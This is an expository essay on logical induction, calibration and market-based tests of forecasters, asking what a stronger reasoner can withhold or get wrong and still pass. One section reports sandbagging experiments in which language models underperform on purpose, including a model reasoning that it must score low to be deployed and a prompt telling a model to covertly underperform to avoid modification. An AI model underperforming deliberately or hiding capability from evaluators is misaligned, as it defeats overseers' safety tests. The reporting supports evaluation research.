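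Traders that are weak individually can sometimes meet this condition together. Suppose each sentence has three yes-or-no features, and each trader sees only the price and one feature. A sentence with none of the features has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and each feature adds 20 percentage points. If sentences with the same price have different chances of being true, at least one feature must be more common among the likelier ones, and a trader who sees that feature can profit. The reasoner therefore has to price each sentence correctly, at 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, which no trader could do alone.

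Suppose there are two independent features, each present in half of the sentences, and a sentence is true exactly when it has both or neither. Half of the sentences are true whether or not a given feature is present, so a trader who looks at only one feature learns nothing about which sentences are true. A reasoner that prices every sentence at 0.50 passes with a squared error of 0.25, while a forecaster who looked at both features would make no errors. An evaluator that needs accurate prices must therefore check whether its traders can at least partly detect each pattern that matters.

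The reasoner needs little computing power to produce such prices once somebody has found a formula for them. Casacuberta and colleagues describe a theorem that, however complicated the truth is, some approximately multicalibrated predictor uses the tests only about 1/ε² times, plus a modest amount of other computation. But learning this predictor from examples can be much harder than running it. Dwork and colleagues also proved that a predictor more efficient than the tests cannot satisfy all of them.

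### Calibration in logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors have related properties for any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, provided that each sentence is provable or refutable. Suppose a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n is between 0.79 and 0.81 on infinitely many days. If the fraction of the sentences priced in that range that are true converges, its limit is between 0.79 and 0.81. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

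They note that a reasoner can cheat on a test of calibration alone by giving a probability of 80 per cent to sentences it is sure are true, to make up for others that it priced too high. Their theorem on unbiasedness makes this harder by letting the traders choose which sentences count. A trader may give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, based on its own calculations and the prices so far, as long as the weights add up to infinity. If the weighted average difference between price and truth converges, it must converge to zero. The cheating reasoner fails this test if a trader can tell the sure sentences from the others.

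### A sequence without a pattern

The floor also determines what a logical inductor does when the traders can find no pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits so far along that nobody knows an efficient way to predict them. They call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run frequency of truth is p in every infinite selection that a trader could make. These selections can be weighted and can depend on the prices. If the sentences about π are pseudorandom with frequency 0.10, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.10.

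The proof uses a trader with a strict budget. Suppose the reasoner's price falls below 0.06 infinitely often. The trader buys only when the price is below 0.08, and it never holds more than one share in total with unknown outcomes. The assumption applies to the selection of shares it buys, so about 10 per cent of them pay out. Once the payout frequency is reliably above 9 per cent, the trader makes at least 0.01 per share on average while its possible losses remain bounded, so it exploits the reasoner. A similar trader sells when the price stays too high.

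The theorem allows a stronger reasoner to be more accurate than the traders. If a reasoner can calculate the digits and prices the sentences near 1 or 0 accordingly, a trader can identify the true sentences from the prices. The sequence is then not pseudorandom in the required sense, and a price near 0.10 is no longer necessary. A price of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.09, while the calculating reasoner's error is close to zero. The traders cannot profit against either reasoner, and a capable reasoner might publish 0.10 without revealing its calculation.

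Two reasoners can disagree forever in this way only if the traders cannot use the prices of one against the other. Suppose the reasoners price a question at p and q. One trader bets against the first reasoner, using q as its forecast, and another bets against the second, using p. Their profits are (q − p)(y − p) and (p − q)(y − q), which add up to (q − p)² whatever the outcome y. If answers are prompt and these squares add up to infinity, at least one of the traders can make unlimited profit while betting a small fraction of its wealth. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) contains a more general version of this result, in which the gambler bets on a forecast between the two. That paper and the earlier *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) measure disagreement by the Hellinger distance instead.

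### When answers are slow

A trader that bets a fraction of its wealth needs each answer before it can set the size of its next bet. If answers are slow, it may have many bets open at once, all depending on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false depending on a single remote digit of π chosen for that cluster. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.50. It will still look badly calibrated most of the time, because each cluster is much larger than all the earlier ones combined.

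Accuracy scores have the same problem. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) replace the digits with fair coins and compare the correct forecast of 0.50 with a "gambler" who always forecasts 1. After a late cluster of heads, the gambler's average squared error is at most about 0.10 and the correct forecaster's is 0.25, so the gambler appears more accurate. After a late cluster of tails, the gambler has a much larger error than the correct forecaster. If a second gambler always forecasts 0, no forecaster can bring its average disadvantage to zero against both.

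So when answers are slow, even the best possible forecaster can fail to match a rival's average score, and the floor derived for prompt answers does not apply. The gambler can't exploit the correct prices, because betting on entire clusters makes its possible losses grow along with its possible gains. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor solve the comparison problem by scoring two forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next prediction. Their algorithm eventually predicts as well as any optimal forecaster available to it, but it has no such guarantee if the best available forecaster is good but not optimal.

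Logical inductors have a similar guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the bias approaches zero on a selection of sentences if a polynomial-time program can work out each answer before the reasoner prices the next sentence selected. They also extended the theorem on pseudorandom sequences to the clusters, where the price approaches 0.50 if the digits are hard to predict. This extension covers only selections that put a limited total weight on the sentences that arise while an answer is outstanding.

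This remedy can take a long time to work. Suppose the answer to the question asked on day n arrives on day 2n, and a trader keeps only one bet open at a time. It bets on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes 20 bets in the first million days. With the prices of 0.50 and forecasts of 0.80 used earlier, its expected profit is 1.80, compared with 90,000 if every answer came the same day. The reasoner must correct the mistake eventually, but it can go a million days without doing so and lose almost nothing.

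### How soon the floor applies

Even when answers arrive promptly, the criterion sets no date by which the reasoner must become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor. They say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, after some day N, the price of the nth sentence is close to the right value by day n, but they set no limit on how large N may be.

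They also proved that nobody can compute a general deadline for a logical inductor's belief in provable sentences. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price falls below any threshold after the deadline. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price approaches a limit below 1, so it eventually falls below some threshold after the deadline. This would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for theories as strong as arithmetic. The result only rules out a method that works for all provable sentences, so deadlines may still exist for simpler questions.

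When the tests are fixed in advance and answers are prompt, there are useful limits on the error after a given number of questions. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives one for defensive forecasting. After T questions, the average error on a list of features is at most M/√T, where M is the greatest length of the vector of features. If each feature marks whether a question belongs to one of 100 sets, M is at most 10. After a million questions, the total error in each set is therefore at most 1 per cent of the total number of questions.

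Calibration at every price within every set takes longer. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), known methods keep the total error after T questions to about T^(2/3), times factors that grow slowly with T and the number of sets. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) notes that many such methods are also forms of defensive forecasting. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes roughly a million examples instead of ten thousand. An evaluator that needs accurate prices by a particular date therefore has to choose its tests in advance and have enough questions it can settle promptly.

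## What can a stronger reasoner get wrong or withhold and still pass?

The accuracy floor compares the reasoner only with forecasts the traders could have made. A stronger reasoner may know much more than the traders could work out and withhold it. It may also be badly wrong in ways the traders can't recognise, or wrong so rarely that no trader wins enough to prove it.

### Withholding what it knows

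In a constructed test of 1,000 sentences, half are true. The reasoner knows which ones, but the answers look random to every trader until they arrive, which they do promptly. As with the digits of π, the reasoner can price the true sentences at 1 and the false ones at 0, or it can price all 1,000 at 0.50. It passes either way because the traders can't profit except by luck, but its average squared error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

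The reasoner can also mix these two policies. Suppose it states the truth on 400 questions and says 0.50 on the other 600, which it chose without regard to their answers. About 300 of the 600 are then true, so 0.50 is a fair price for them. The average squared error is 0.15, and the reasoner passes again.

The reasoner would fail if its choice of which answers to withhold depended on the answers themselves. Suppose it prices 400 true sentences at 1 and the remaining 600 at 0.50, but only 100 of those 600 are true. A trader who sells one share of each of the 600 receives 300 and pays out 100. To pass, the reasoner would have to lower the price to about 0.17, and the evaluator would then learn that most of these sentences are false.

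A reasoner that inverts the truth also fails. If it prices the true sentences at 0 and the false ones at 1, a trader who buys at 0 and sells at 1 gains 1 on every question. The trader needs no knowledge of the subject, because it can get every answer by reversing the prices.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives a general rule for how much an expert can withhold. The expert knows the true chances and makes daily forecasts for a decision-maker, who checks only whether they are calibrated. She may have her own reasons to influence the decisions. The rule applies when outcomes come from a stationary and ergodic process, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and can be learned from a long enough record. In the long run, calibrated forecasts must then be a "mean-preserving contraction" of the truthful ones, which means the expert may pool days with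 different chances as long as she announces the pool's average chance. Conversely, any such pooling can pass if it uses a finite number of different forecasts.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test if she claims less than she knows, but not if she claims more. In one of their examples, each day has an 80 per cent chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 per cent after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster says only 60 or 40 per cent. Over ten days, she passes because it rains on three of the five days for which she said 60 and two of the five for which she said 40. A third forecaster says 100 per cent after rain and 0 per cent after a dry day. She fails because it rains on only four of the five days when she was certain it would.

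Pooling can make individual forecasts very wrong. Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5 or 95 per cent. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform for longer, while precise ones improve its reputation. For some values of these two benefits, the calibrated policy that serves the platform best announces only 15 or 85 per cent. The platform announces 85 on one in nine of the days when the true chance is 5 per cent. For each such day, it announces 85 on eight days when the chance is 95, so the forecast of 85 is right on average.

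### What the traders can force the reasoner to reveal

Traders also check calibration on every set they can recognise, so the reasoner faces a stricter rule. Any calibrated coarsening of its knowledge passes if it keeps everything the traders can detect. Suppose the traders can pick out 500 of the 1,000 questions, and 70 per cent of those are true, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. A price of 0.50 throughout now fails, because a trader can profit by buying the first 500 and selling the others. The reasoner's prices must average roughly 0.70 on the first half and 0.30 on the second. If it reveals nothing more, its squared error falls to 0.21.

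Logical relations between questions can force a stronger reasoner to reveal more. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about 3 if a polynomial-time program can write down the constraint. A reasoner that knows which three are true could hide this by pricing all seven at 3/7, or about 0.43. If it prices two of the true ones at 1, the other five prices must add up to 1, so it could set each at 0.20. If it prices all three at 1, it must price the other four at 0, which reveals that they are false.

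The traders can also limit how long the reasoner delays. Suppose the price of every sentence in some sequence eventually rises to at least 0.90. By a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call preemptive learning, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence must then already be close to 0.90 or higher on day n, for large enough n. Otherwise a trader could buy early and sell after the price rises. But if half the prices will rise to 1 and half will fall to 0, the trader doesn't know which sentences to buy, and the reasoner can stay at 0.50 until the answers arrive.

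*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result for predictions about people. A predictor meets the paper's standard if no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. Suppose half of the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can guess which are which much better than chance. Predicting 1/2 for everyone then meets the standard, and the paper describes this prediction as the best understanding that is computationally feasible. That description fits an observer's own forecast, but when the forecast comes from a stronger reasoner, the observer can't tell whether the reasoner could have done better.

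### Do AI systems withhold what they know?

Whether a reasoner would withhold knowledge depends on its aims, and the theory assumes nothing about them. Language models provide some evidence on this question. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test of ability "sandbagging".

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review that compares research on AI scheming with the earlier search for language in apes, describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, although it readily gave the correct answers under control instructions. In the second, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that they would not deploy it if more than 50 per cent of its answers were correct. The model did worse than it did without this warning,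 and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The first experiment shows only that a model can follow an instruction to fail. The second is closer to a choice, since the model had to connect the warning with its goal, but the researchers supplied both.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about the consequences of an evaluation could lead models with no training in deception to underperform. The effect depended on the task. In coding tasks, models stated in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, but then wrote correct code. The paper suggests that having to produce code that runs makes it harder to act on such an intention.

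A stronger reasoner can underperform by deliberately giving wrong answers, which resemble the inverted prices above. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test for this from clinical neuropsychology, where examiners use it to identify patients who exaggerate their difficulties. A patient who doesn't know the answers on a multiple-choice test will score near chance, so one who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

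The experiment tested for such scores in small language models instructed to underperform, and found them in none of its 12 conditions. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that one of the models, Llama-3-8B, had instead favoured certain positions in the list of answers, choosing option E 31.8 per cent of the time and option F 26.1 per cent. A model can do this without knowing any answers, so a low score of this kind is little evidence of what it knows. But the preference is itself a pattern, and if a reasoner overpriced options E and F in the same way, a trader could profit by selling them without understanding the questions.

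*Propensities Please* (October 2026) gives a model data-analysis questions and treats the ability to answer them as a sign that the model could falsify research results. The model is told that its goal is to help as many users as possible, that a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would lead to modifications that prevent it from pursuing this goal, and that it should therefore covertly underperform. A question counts as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges the error deliberate after reading the whole transcript, including the reasoning.

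The second condition is necessary because, as *Propensities Please* points out, sandbagging is a shortfall relative to the model's real ability, which the tester may not know. Traders can't judge this because they have no access to the reasoning. Most of these experiments told the models to underperform or gave them a reason to, so they are evidence that models can withhold and sometimes will when they see a reason. They don't show how often models withhold without such prompting, and none asked a model to set prices for traders.

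### Errors that cancel out

A reasoner can also pass with prices that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose it prices 1,000 claims at 0.60, and 40 per cent of one set of 500 are true and 80 per cent of the other. Since 600 of the 1,000 are true, a trader who can't tell the sets apart breaks even on average. A trader who can tell them apart sells the first set, buys the second, and gains an average of 0.20 per share. The prices are the same whether the reasoner missed the difference between the sets or chose to hide it.

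Traders can profit even if they sometimes confuse the sets. If a trader assigns each question to the right set 60 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of the questions it assigns to the second set are true, and so are 56 per cent of those it assigns to the first. It can therefore gain an average of 0.04 per share. In the long run, the error can persist only if the traders do no better than chance at telling the sets apart.

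Dwork and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that one can learn a model that withstands very powerful scrutiny, but that the model need not be close to the truth. One can therefore also learn an "incorrect" model whose faults no efficient inspection will find. Dividing the cases into ever smaller groups doesn't solve the problem. As they note, modern predictors may use so many measurements that every patient or borrower is unique, and a group of one person has only a single outcome, not a frequency to compare with the prediction.

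Whether errors cancel out also depends on the mix of questions. If 900 of the next 1,000 questions come from the first set, only 440 will be true, and a price of 0.60 will be too high by 0.16 on average. A trader that tracks the average can then profit by selling, even if it can't tell the sets apart, and the reasoner will have to lower its price. But by then the reasoner will have overpriced many questions.

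### Errors too few to matter to the criterion

The logical induction criterion permits any error that the reasoner makes on only a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor.

To prove this, they take a trader that exploits one of two markets whose prices are the same from some day onwards, and build a copy of it for the other market. For the days before the prices agree, the copy uses stored prices from the first market. There are only finitely many of these, so the copy still runs in polynomial time. Once the prices agree, it places the same orders as the original, so the two traders' total gains can differ only by a fixed amount from the earlier days. Since the original has unlimited gains and bounded losses, the copy does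 too. Therefore, some trader can exploit one market if and only if some trader can exploit the other.

The limit on errors that continue forever is strictest when the reasoner claims certainty. A trader who sells a share at a price of 1 loses nothing if the sentence is true and gains 1 if it is false. An inexploitable reasoner can therefore be wrong at a price of 1 only finitely often among questions that the settlement process decides. At a price of 0.99, it can be wrong on one question in a hundred forever, as long as no trader can recognise in advance where the errors are more common.

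### How many wins count as evidence?

An evaluator can't wait forever, so it has to decide how large a profit counts as evidence of bad prices rather than luck. Ville's inequality provides a threshold. Suppose the prices are the true chances, and a trader starts with 1 unit of money and never goes into debt. Then the chance that the trader's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, 2023). *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains, following Ville, that a gambler who keeps betting until he has won the casino's entire capital is unlikely to succeed. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) applies the inequality at the customary false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, where the trader must multiply its money by 20. The evaluator may check the trader's money as often as it likes without raising this rate.

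With many traders, one of them may do well by luck. *E-values* (2019) shows that one can combine the evidence from several such bets by averaging it. An evaluator with 1,000 traders can therefore give each of them a thousandth of one unit and raise an alarm if their total ever reaches 20. If all but one of the traders lose everything, the remaining trader has to multiply its money by 20,000 to trigger the alarm.

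A trader that stakes everything on a question priced at 0.50 doubles its money if it wins. Fourteen straight wins multiply its money by 16,384, which is not enough to raise an alarm, but 15 multiply it by 32,768, which is. With a million traders, the winner needs to multiply its money by 20 million, which takes 25 straight wins. Traders expose confident errors sooner. If the reasoner prices a false sentence at 0.99, a trader who bets against it pays 0.01 to receive 1, multiplying its stake by 100. The table shows how many straight wins a lone successful trader needs at an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

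| Number of traders | Required multiple | Wins against prices of 0.50 | Wins against false sentences at 0.90 | Wins against false sentences at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 25 | 8 | 4 |

Making the class of traders a thousand times larger therefore requires only ten more wins at a price of 0.50. Imperfect traders take longer. Among 1,000 traders, one that uses Kelly betting and is right 80 per cent of the time against prices of 0.50 would typically need about 50 questions. For the two sets priced at 0.60, a trader would need about 115 questions if it recognises them perfectly and about 3,000 if it recognises them 60 per cent of the time.

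### When a few questions carry most of the stakes

The accuracy floor and the trading profits don't depend on how important each question is. Suppose that almost everything at stake depends on ten of the 1,000 questions. A reasoner that says 0.50 on those ten and states the truth on the rest has an average squared error of 0.0025, which looks nearly perfect. Even a trader that picks out all ten and wins every bet multiplies its money by only 1,024, far below the factor of 20,000 it needs.

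The evaluator can improve its chances by deciding in advance which questions matter most. *E-values* shows that weighted averages are valid as well as equal ones, so the evaluator could give half of the starting money to one trader that bets only on the important questions. That trader would have to multiply its money by only 40, which takes six straight wins at 0.50. It would still need some way to predict the answers, so this doesn't help against withholding when the answers look random to every trader.

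Withholding on the important questions does the least harm if the evaluator treats a price of 0.50 as a sign that it needs other evidence. Withholding is more dangerous when a low score itself leads to a decision. For example, an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities may take poor performance as a sign that a system is safe to release.

Errors that cancel out across two sets of questions matter most when the important questions are mainly in one set. If they are all in the set in which 40 per cent are true, a price of 0.60 misleads the evaluator on every one of them, even though the average over both sets is accurate.

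Rare errors are the most serious of the three gaps because a single one may cause all the harm. Dwork and colleagues note that a predictor can pass one of their tests by being right on average over random inputs while it "can err completely on some inputs". In a test with 1,000 equally funded traders, a reasoner could price two important false sentences at 0.99, and a trader who bet everything against both would still have too little money to trigger the alarm. If that trader had started with half the money, the first error would trigger the alarm, but only after the answer arrived.

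## What is guaranteed about questions that are never settled?

The traders can show how accurate a reasoner is only through answers that eventually arrive, and some questions never get one. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. A settlement process that outputs the theorems of Peano arithmetic will therefore leave some sentences undecided forever. Outside mathematics, an evaluator may want to know who committed a crime that left no evidence, or what would have happened under a law that was never passed.

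The accuracy floor compares prices with outcomes, so it doesn't cover questions that are never settled. But traders can still profit from an undecided sentence if its price keeps swinging, conflicts with the prices of related sentences, or comes too close to 0 or 1.

### Steady, consistent and never certain

Suppose the price of an undecided sentence keeps falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader buys one share when the price is below 0.40, sells it when the price is above 0.60, and repeats, gaining at least 0.20 each time without having to predict the next swing. It holds at most one share, so it never risks more than 0.40. If the swings never stop, the trader exploits the reasoner, so a logical inductor's price for every sentence must converge.

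Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices even when a question is never settled. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences, A and B, that nobody can prove, although "A or B" is provable. Suppose the reasoner prices A at 0.20 and B at 0.30, and a trader buys ten shares of each for a total of 5. Once the settlement process outputs "A or B", at least one of the sentences is true in every world still open, so the shares are worth at least 10. The trader has gained at least 5, although neither sentence will ever be settled. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader exploits it.

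Garrabrant and colleagues used arguments like this to prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor obey the axioms of probability. The price of every provable sentence converges to 1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to 0. If A provably implies B, the limiting price of B is at least as high as that of A, even if neither can be proved or refuted.

A third kind of trader exploits a market that becomes certain about an undecided sentence. Suppose the sentence's price falls towards 0. A trader with 1 unit of money spends 0.50 on a share when the price reaches 0.50, 0.25 on another when it reaches 0.25, and so on. It never spends more than 1, but its number of shares grows without limit. Since the settlement process never refutes the sentence, there is always an open world in which every share pays 1. If the trader cannot exploit the market, the limiting price must therefore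 be above 0. A similar trader who buys the negation keeps the price below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

The limiting price of a sentence that is never settled also has a proven minimum distance from 0 and 1. For a sentence that a program of k bits can write out, the limiting price is at least C/2ᵏ if the sentence is not refutable, and at most 1 − C/2ᵏ if it is not provable. C is a positive constant that may differ from one reasoner to another, so the theorem does not give the evaluator a numerical bound. By a related theorem, if a program can list infinitely many sentences that are all consistent with one another and with the axioms, their limiting prices all stay above a single positive number.

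### Two good reasoners that never agree

These constraints leave a lot of freedom. Suppose somebody tossed a coin many times without recording the results, and the settlement process provides no information about the tosses. The sentences "the first toss was heads", "the first two tosses were heads" and so on are all consistent with one another, so a logical inductor's limiting prices for them stay above some positive number, say 0.01. The first seven tosses have 128 possible sequences, whose limiting prices add up to 1, so at least one sequence has a limiting price of 1/128 or less, which is below 0.008. Suppose that sequence has tails on tosses 2 and 5 and heads on the rest.

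We can build a second reasoner that copies the first one's prices but swaps heads and tails on tosses 2 and 5. Its limiting price for seven heads is below 0.008, while the first reasoner's is at least 0.01. Any trader that exploited the second reasoner could exploit the first by making the same swap in its orders. Since no settled statement involves the tosses, the swap doesn't change the trader's possible gains and losses. So the second reasoner is also a logical inductor, and the two disagree forever. With longer records the disagreement can be much larger, because some record of 20 tosses must have a limiting price below one in a million.

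When questions are settled promptly, traders can profit from the difference between two reasoners' prices until the prices converge. When questions are never settled, the traders run out of money. Suppose one reasoner prices a sentence at 0.30 and the other at 0.70. A trader who believes the second can spend 1 unit on about 3.3 shares from the first. It could gain about 2.3, but it never receives a payment that would let it buy more. A trader allowed to deal with both reasoners could buy at 0.30 and sell at 0.70 for a certain profit, but this would show only that the reasoners disagree, not which of them is wrong.

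### The consistency of Peano arithmetic

The ban on certainty can penalize a reasoner for being certain of something true. Peano arithmetic is consistent if none of its proofs ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Nearly all mathematicians believe that it is consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory prove it. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. It also cannot prove its own inconsistency, as long as everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. So if questions are settled only by proof in Peano arithmetic, this one is never settled.

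Suppose a reasoner has worked through the set theory proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and prices that statement at 1 every day. Its price for the negation is then 0, so a trader takes one free share of the negation each day. After n days the trader cannot lose anything, and it holds n shares that would each pay 1 in a world where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The settlement process never rules out all such worlds, so the trader's possible gain grows without limit and the trader exploits the reasoner.

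The trader can still exploit the reasoner if its price approaches 1 gradually. If the price on day n is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the trader can buy one share of the negation every day and never spend more than 1 in total. But if the price stays at 0.999, 1 unit of money buys only 1,000 shares, and the possible gain stops at 999. The reasoner therefore avoids exploitation at 0.999, and would at 0.999999, as long as it keeps some fixed amount of doubt. It may even claim certainty for a million days, because it then gives away only a million shares.

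A logical inductor can become confident in each instance of a general claim and still have to doubt the claim itself. For each n, Peano arithmetic can prove that none of its proofs of at most n characters ends in a contradiction, by checking them all. A logical inductor's price for the nth such sentence on day n therefore approaches 1, but its price for the claim that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction must approach a limit below 1. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as it sees more of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

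A reasoner that knows more than the settlement process can therefore fail the criterion by stating what it knows. The trader in this example never receives any money, though, so an evaluator who raises an alarm only when a trader has actually won enough money would not raise one here. That evaluator avoids punishing the reasoner for being right, but would also do nothing about a reasoner that gave away shares in a true sentence that never settles.

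The evaluator could instead accept the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom. It can do this with the same reasoner by using conditional prices. If the reasoner prices "Peano arithmetic is consistent" at 0.90, and the conjunction of that sentence with A at 0.72, the price of A given consistency is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the conditional prices of a logical inductor also form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. But the enlarged set cannot prove its own consistency, so the evaluator faces the same difficulty with the sentence that states it.

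### Prices that have stopped moving

A logical inductor's limiting prices don't themselves satisfy the criterion. Suppose a reasoner published those limits from the first day and never changed them. In the coin example, we can build a record one toss at a time, always adding the result that gives the new record the lower price. The prices of the two possible continuations add up to the price of the record so far, so the price at least halves with every toss. After ten tosses it is at most 1/1,024.

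A trader can go through all the finite records one by one. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends 1 unit on the next record. Prices never change, so it always gets its money back and is never down by more than 1. On the day it buys the cheap record of ten tosses, it has at least 1,024 shares and is ahead by at least 1,023 in a world where the tosses came out that way. With the cheap record of 20 tosses, it is ahead by more than a million. Its possible gain has no limit, so it exploits the fixed prices. Against a logical inductor, whose prices can change each day, the same trader may sell for less than it paid, and those losses can add up.

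Whether this is a defect is debatable. If a reasoner's beliefs improve every day, one might expect the beliefs it is approaching to meet the criterion too, and on that view the criterion is too strict. The trader gets rich only if the tosses follow one particular infinite record, which no program can list. If a program could list it, the theorem about lists would keep the prices of the record's beginnings above some positive number. Even if the tosses do follow that record, the trader is down by 1 on most days and far ahead on only a few.

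These objections suggest two weaker criteria. One would count a trader's gains only if the worlds in which it gets rich have positive probability. The other would require the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity instead of rising and falling back. The second may not be enough, since a more careful trader could, according to a proof sketch, meet this requirement against any fixed prices.

The main defence of the original criterion is that fixed prices can suit only one settlement process. They already contain everything that process will ever prove, so a reasoner that used them would have foreknowledge rather than an ability to learn. According to an unpublished result that its discoverers have described only informally, there is a weaker criterion that allows fixed prices, but any method that meets it for every settlement process also meets the original one. If that is right, the choice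 of criterion matters little for a general method of reasoning. It matters more to an evaluator with one settlement process and one reasoner, because a reasoner that had finished thinking and only repeated its conclusions would fail the original criterion.

### Bets that end in a game

Another way to handle undecided sentences is to change what a share pays. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction ties every price to a formal theory and cannot justify trusting that theory. It also makes no use of the relation between a general claim and its instances.

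Some claims are easy to bet on. "Bob will die" is verifiable, so a share can pay 1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so a share can pay 1 immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. But many claims are neither verifiable nor falsifiable. One example is the claim that some column of an infinite board of black and white squares is entirely black. No finite observation can confirm this, because a column that looks black may contain a white square further up, or refute it, because there are always more columns to check.

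Looking at a larger part of the board each day does not always settle the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a board where column 1 is black only in row 1, column 2 only in rows 1 and 2, column 3 only in rows 1 to 3, and so on. On day t, an observer who looks at the first t rows and columns sees that column t is black all the way up, so the claim looks true every day. But the claim is false, because every column eventually turns white. They also prove that no computable rule for paying out can approach the right answer for every sentence once the sentences may contain four or more alternations of "for every" and "there is".

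They propose that traders bet on a game, adapting an idea from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In its simplest form, a verifier names a column and then a falsifier names a row. The verifier's share pays 1 if the square at that position is black, and the falsifier's share pays 1 if it is white. On the board just described, the falsifier can always win by naming the row numbered one higher than the column. In general, the verifier chooses an example wherever the sentence contains "there is", and the falsifier chooses a case wherever it contains "for every". The game always ends in a claim that somebody can check by a finite calculation or observation.

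Each trader supplies a program that makes its moves. The price-setter matches buyers of a sentence with buyers of its negation and uses each side's moves against the other, so it wins exactly as many games as it loses. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader in their market can exploit these prices and that the prices converge. The price of a sentence approaches 1 if some computable strategy for the verifier beats every computable falsifier, and 0 if some computable strategy for the falsifier beats every computable verifier.

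In these bets, the falsifier can win against "Peano arithmetic is consistent" only by producing a proof of a contradiction, which anyone can check. If no such proof exists, the verifier cannot lose, and the price approaches 1. A reasoner can also safely give away shares of the negation, because exploitation in this market depends on the cash that traders actually receive.

Other sentences remain open because a true sentence may have no computable winning strategy. Take the claim that for every program there is a number of steps within which it stops, if it ever stops. This is true because each program either stops at some step or never stops. In the game, the falsifier names a program, the verifier names a number of steps, and the falsifier tries to name a later step at which the program stops. A program that always won as the verifier would solve the halting problem, which no program can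 do. The falsifier has no sure strategy either, because whichever program it names, some verifier will reply with a large enough number. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the sentence's price, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their result "somewhat weak".

The theorem also assumes that every possible player eventually joins the market and that running players takes no resources. A weak evaluator has only a few players. Suppose a reasoner prices "this program never crashes" at 0.99, but the program crashes on a single input that the evaluator's players would take centuries to find. In the full market, some player would start out with that input written into it, and the price would eventually fall. In the evaluator's market, the falsifiers keep failing, so the false claim looks sound. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that some players may need more resources than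 others, and suggest a separate market for players so that the estimate can include those resources. A player may also pass while it works out a move, so a practical version would need deadlines.

### Checking forecasts before the answers arrive

Consistency is the only one of the three constraints on undecided prices that an evaluator can test in finite time, because no finite record proves that a price will converge or stay away from 0. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 as a way to evaluate AI systems whose answers nobody can verify. They found that the language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent answers to forecasting questions, even when the check only compared a question with its negation.

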